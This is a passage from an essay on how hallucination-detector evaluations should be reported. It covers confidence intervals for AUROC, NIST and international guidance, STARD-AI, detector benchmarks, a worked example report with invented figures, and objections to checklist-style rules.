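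His invented example shows why the second table matters. A model called Dreadnought beats one called Galleon on two of three tests, by about three points each time, and loses the third by 2.5 points. The data establish only Galleon's lead, which comes from 5,000 questions and has an interval of 1.2 to 3.8 points. The intervals for both of Dreadnought's wins include zero, partly because one of the tests has just 164 questions, so someone counting wins would choose Dreadnought based on differences that may be due to chance.

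Miller also found that publishing confidence intervals isn't enough if they are calculated incorrectly. The technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models used a formula for right-or-wrong scores even where scores could be fractions, which probably made those intervals too wide. Other intervals were probably too narrow because the calculation didn't account for several questions sharing a passage.

Government guidance on language-model tests is recent and voluntary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of its AI 800-2 guidance on 30 January 2026, with comments open until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. A companion NIST publication, AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark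 from its accuracy on similar questions. It uses data from 22 language models on three benchmarks to demonstrate statistical models for estimating uncertainty. The same distinction applies to detectors, because a finished detector's AUC on a set of scored answers measures its performance on those answers, while the confidence interval concerns its performance on new answers of the same kind.

In July 2026, ten governments and government bodies built on the NIST draft in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). They wrote it for outside evaluators who measure what a model can do, so detectors are not its subject, but much of its advice applies. Evaluators should:

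- report standard errors or intervals;
- run several trials per question;
- use a power analysis to decide how many questions they need;
- check any judge model against human ratings on a representative sample;
- keep full logs with the model version, provider, code version and settings, including a record of the settings they tried and discarded.

The document's glossary also describes preregistration, which means settling the experiments before the data exist, as best practice.

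One of its rules of thumb, which suggests keeping 70 to 80% of the items for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final evaluation, could mislead a detector's maker. On a dataset of 500 answers, that leaves 100 to 150 for testing. With balanced classes and an AUC of 0.80, the 95% interval would be ±0.09 with 100 answers and ±0.07 with 150. The International Network cautions that the size of the tuning set usually matters more than the percentage, and the same is true of the test set.

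Medicine has had such rules for longer, because doctors also judge tests by AUROC. The 2015 STARD guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy asks authors for the intended sample size and the reason for it, how they handled missing and indeterminate results, and a measure of precision such as a 95% interval. It also asks for a diagram of participants' progress through the study that shows where any dropped out. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and many co-authors, 2025) adapts this guideline. It has 40 items, 14 of them new and four revised, according to the *AUDIT-AI — STARD-AI 2025 reporting checklist*, which one research project used to map its protocol to the guideline.

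EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* describes reporting guidelines as recommendations, though a journal can require its authors to follow them. The participant diagram is the part of STARD that would be most useful for detector papers to copy. Refusals, answers without a usable label and crashed runs all remove examples between the published dataset and the AUC, and papers seldom report all these losses in one place.

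### Proposals for hallucination detectors

General guidance doesn't cover problems specific to hallucination benchmarks, such as labels that depend on answer length. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) listed the properties a detector benchmark should have and found no existing benchmark with all of them. They considered the largest gaps to be that few benchmarks tested answers based on long retrieved documents, partly because long texts are hard for people to annotate, and that none supplied realistic label errors for stress-testing detectors.

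Chen and colleagues' benchmark, TRIVIA+, has human labels and three additional sets of labels with deliberate errors, where the chance of an error depends on the example. Such errors are useful to simulate because they can change how detectors rank. Reporting a detector's AUC under the human labels and under each faulty set shows how far the result depends on careful annotation. Chen and colleagues found that label errors hindered detection. They also found that a basic judge model performed competitively with popular detectors, so any comparison should include a plain judge prompt.

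Their requirements concern the benchmark, whereas OpenHalDet, from June 2026, standardises the experiment, including the labelling. Someone other than the detector's maker then chooses the datasets and prepares the competing detectors, which removes two ways comparisons go wrong. OpenHalDet also measures the resources each of its 16 detectors uses, which matters because a detector that needs ten extra answers per question should perform well enough to justify them.

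An error in a shared protocol, such as a bias in OpenHalDet's judge model, affects every detector at once, and testing more detectors won't reveal it. A detector's maker can use the shared protocol to compare it with rivals but still needs a second set of labels for at least some of the data.

Dubanowska and colleagues proposed guidelines for evaluating detectors after they found that ReDeEP's score on RAGTruth came largely from recognising the task. Their experiments support reporting separate scores for each task, comparing the detector with ordinary logistic regression and with a rule that uses only the task, and testing it on data not used for tuning. These additions would have exposed the problem in the first paper that pooled the three tasks, and all but the last require little extra work.

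### What recent publications report

The following table lists five papers and one package page from 2025 and 2026 as examples, not as a survey. All six give enough detail to check, so they probably report more than is usual.

| Publication | Runs or split | Examples | Uncertainty | Weak results shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2025) | Five seeds | About 33 test answers on NQ-Open (inferred) | Standard deviation over seeds | Accuracy near 0.55 on NQ-Open |
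| Sharma and colleagues (2026) | Five splits | Nearly 10,000 questions on TriviaQA, far fewer usable ones elsewhere | Standard deviation, trained detectors only | No lead in two of eight settings |
| Bera and colleagues (2026) | Five seeds, each listed, and cross-validation | 7,617 questions in all | Standard deviation, and a bootstrap interval from one seed | Large spread on SQuAD 2.0 |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) | A fifth held out | 499 to 1,634 per dataset, with class counts | Bootstrap intervals for main results | 0.47 on RAGTruth for their own probe |
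| HalluScan (2026) | One set of 600 answers | 50 per model and dataset | Bootstrap interval for its ARC-Challenge result | Scores below 0.5 and 18 undefined AUROCs |
| styxx 5.0.0 (April 2026) | Three seeds | "n=150/dataset", meaning unclear | ± without a definition | Two scores marked as failures |

All six publications report some measure of uncertainty and some weak results, but they don't all measure the same kind of uncertainty. Four report how much the score varies between runs, and three report how much it would vary with different test answers. Only Bera and colleagues report both, and their bootstrap interval is for a single run, not for the average reported beside it.

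A rule that only required error bars would therefore change little, because the six papers would already pass it and readers still couldn't compare them. The missing information is mostly descriptive: what the number after the ± means, how many answers of each class it is based on, and whether the list of datasets is complete.

### A filled-in report

The next table shows what a sufficient entry for one dataset could look like, with rows and columns swapped to fit the page. The detector is a probe and all the numbers are invented, but the intervals agree with the formulas for AUROC (own calculations).

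| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Plan | NQ-Open, one of six datasets listed publicly before the first run |
| Answers | 3,610 questions, one answer each from a named model; 110 refusals removed |
| Training answers | 2,500 |
| Test answers | 1,000, of which 400 hallucinated and 600 correct |
| Labels | Named judge model, prompt attached; people agreed with 184 of 200 randomly chosen labels |
| Seeds | Five; each changes the training sample and the starting weights, while the test answers stay fixed |
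| Single runs | 0.806, 0.813, 0.798, 0.817, 0.811 |
| Average | 0.809, standard deviation 0.007 |
| 95% interval from the test answers | 0.780 to 0.838 |
| Best rival | Semantic entropy, 0.790; lead of 0.019, paired interval −0.007 to 0.045 |
| Controls | Answer length 0.62; text-only classifier 0.66; probe under a second judge's labels 0.796 |
| Fixed threshold | Flags 136 of 400 hallucinated answers and 30 of 600 correct ones |
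| Unfamiliar data | 0.64 on RAGTruth's questions without retraining; full entry below |
| Declared failure | Answers that are numbers (90 hallucinated, 90 correct): 0.56, interval 0.48 to 0.64 |
| Suspected cause | The probe reads the activations before the model has written the number |
| Files | Scores and labels for all 1,000 test answers; code version |

Before the first run, the maker publishes a dated list of the datasets, the answering models, the labelling rule, the seeds and what will count as a failure, for example an interval whose lower end is under 0.60. Readers can then tell if a dataset is missing from the results, although a maker could still try everything in private and write the list afterwards. If the model makes no mistakes on one of the six datasets, the report still includes that dataset, with its counts and the result marked "undefined".

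The entry gives several counts because each has a different use. The 110 refusals are answers the detector never had to judge. The 400 hallucinated answers limit the precision, and the 600 correct ones set the maximum number of false alarms. Each question has only one answer, so there is no grouping to correct for. An entry for a dataset with six answers per question would also need to give the number of questions.

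The test answers stay fixed across seeds, and each seed draws a new training sample from the 2,500 answers with replacement. The spread over seeds then shows how much results vary with the training sample, while the interval shows how much they vary with the choice of test answers. Every competing detector is tested on the same 1,000 answers. Redrawing the whole split for each seed would mix the two sources of variation in one number and make the five test sets overlap.

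The maker gets the interval by bootstrapping the test answers. For each redraw, the maker calculates the AUC of all five trained probes and averages them, so the interval applies to the average in the line above it. In this example, adding the variation between seeds widens the ±0.029 interval by less than 0.001. Someone who downloads only one of the five probes should allow about ±0.032. Doubling the number of test answers would narrow the interval to about ±0.020, so the next day's work should go into labelling more answers rather than training more seeds.

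The maker picks the best rival on validation data, before looking at the test scores. The entry assumes a correlation of 0.6 between the two AUCs, and the interval for the lead then includes zero, so the maker can't claim that the probe is better. The entry does support a more modest claim that some users will find more useful: the probe is unlikely to be worse than semantic entropy by more than about 0.007, and it doesn't need several extra answers to every question. A line on compute, measured as OpenHalDet does, would show how much the probe saves.

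The control scores help check whether labels or wording give the answer away. The probe scores 0.149 higher than the text-only classifier, with a paired interval of 0.111 to 0.187 at a correlation of 0.3 between them, so wording alone doesn't explain the result. The second judge's labels lower the AUC by 0.013, which suggests that the choice of judge matters less here than it did for Mistral's answers in *The Illusion of Progress*. The score on RAGTruth's questions is much lower, and it is the better starting point for a user with retrieved documents.

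Error rates at a fixed threshold show what an AUC means in practice. The developer chooses the threshold on validation data so that the probe wrongly flags about 5% of correct answers, then keeps it fixed. At that threshold, the probe misses about two-thirds of hallucinations, which few readers would guess from an AUC of 0.81.

**The report should describe the failure in as much detail as the success.** If the probe worked as well on numerical answers as on others, a sample of 180 would normally give an AUC between about 0.75 and 0.87, so the small sample does not explain the observed 0.56. The report should state whether the maker planned to examine numerical answers separately or noticed the problem afterwards, because a search through many subgroups will turn up a weak one by chance. It should also present the proposed cause as a suspicion and name a test that could refute it. Here, the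 maker could read the activations after the last token of the number. If the AUC stayed at 0.56, the explanation would be wrong.

The last line is the most useful for checking the rest. For each test answer, the file holds an identifier, both labels, the five probe scores, and the scores of the rival and the two baselines. The whole test set has 8,000 scores, which take up well under a megabyte. If a licence forbids publishing the text, identifiers are enough for anyone who has the dataset. With the file, a reader can recalculate every interval, test a new detector against this one on the same answers, or look for a subgroup the maker never considered. A similar file could settle the questions about Hussain and Kantarcioglu's intervals in minutes.

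### A shorter version for small teams

A team of one or two people may not have time for all this. The International Network leaves open which practices evaluators with little money should put first. Detector teams could reasonably start by reporting whatever a reader can't reconstruct. A reader can calculate an approximate interval from the AUC and the two class counts, but can't work out the counts themselves or which datasets the team tried and left out.

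The following note contains the essentials for the same invented probe:

> The detector's AUC on NQ-Open was 0.81, measured on 400 hallucinated and 600 correct test answers. A judge model labeled the answers, and its prompt is attached. Three runs with new training samples and the same test answers gave AUCs of 0.806, 0.813 and 0.798. Answer length alone gave 0.62. We tried two other datasets, TriviaQA, where the AUC was 0.84, and DROP, where the detector failed with an AUC of 0.52. Class counts and scores for every answer are in the attached file.

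The short report takes five minutes to write and leaves out the paired comparison, the second set of labels and the text-only classifier. Without the paired comparison, the team should not claim that its detector outperforms any other. A reader can work out an interval of about 0.78 to 0.83 from the counts. If the detector involves no training or random sampling, one run is enough, and the team can say so.

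If there is time for one more check, it should probably be of the labels. Reading 200 random answers at two minutes each takes a little under seven hours (own calculation), and no other part of the full report can reveal an error in the labels.

### Objections

The extra computation required is a fair objection to only some items. Class counts, single-run values and a list of the datasets require none once the experiments are over, and refitting a probe on stored activations requires little. Repeating a large judge model requires much more, so it is reasonable to repeat it on only part of the test set. With a test set of 1,000 answers, three passes over 200 of them take 600 calls instead of 3,000 and still show roughly how often the judge's verdict changes. NeurIPS accepts computational expense as a reason for omitting error bars, which seems too generous for a detector's AUC, because an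 interval can be calculated from the test answers without running anything again.

A more serious worry is that researchers will fill in the form and learn nothing from it. *standard error of what now* (Recht, 2025) criticises the growth of the NeurIPS question on error bars from one line in 2021 into a longer set of statistical rules. Recht calls the original question "not the worst", since a randomised method may be stable or wildly variable and it is good to know which. But he sees the additions as one research culture trying to strangle a more successful one.

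The evidence on detectors partly supports Recht's objection. Bera and colleagues published a correct bootstrap interval for the wrong number, and an author in their position could honestly tick "yes" on a checklist item about error bars. For a method like perplexity on stored answers, error bars over seeds would be zero, which would satisfy the rule but give the reader no useful information. More rules of this kind wouldn't help much. Publishing the detector scores would help, because a sceptic could check the result without trusting the checklist, and the benchmark's maker would need to do less statistics. Recht's objection is a good argument against long checklists, but it is a weak reason not to report how many hallucinations were in the test set.

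A declared failure may also be a sales technique. Admitting one weakness makes a maker appear honest, and it loses the maker few sales if few customers need the detector for that use. styxx's page could have this effect, whatever its maker intended. In November 2026 it still listed two failures, and a reader impressed by them could miss that the RAGTruth score was no longer there.

It is better to judge a report by whether its results match a list drawn up beforehand, and whether that list included the rule for failure, than by how many failures it declares. Rewarding makers for declaring failures would lead them to declare more for show. Where no list exists, readers can check which of the datasets commonly used by rivals are missing. They should also compare detectors only on datasets that both makers report, so that a maker isn't penalized for publishing failures on datasets the other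 left out.
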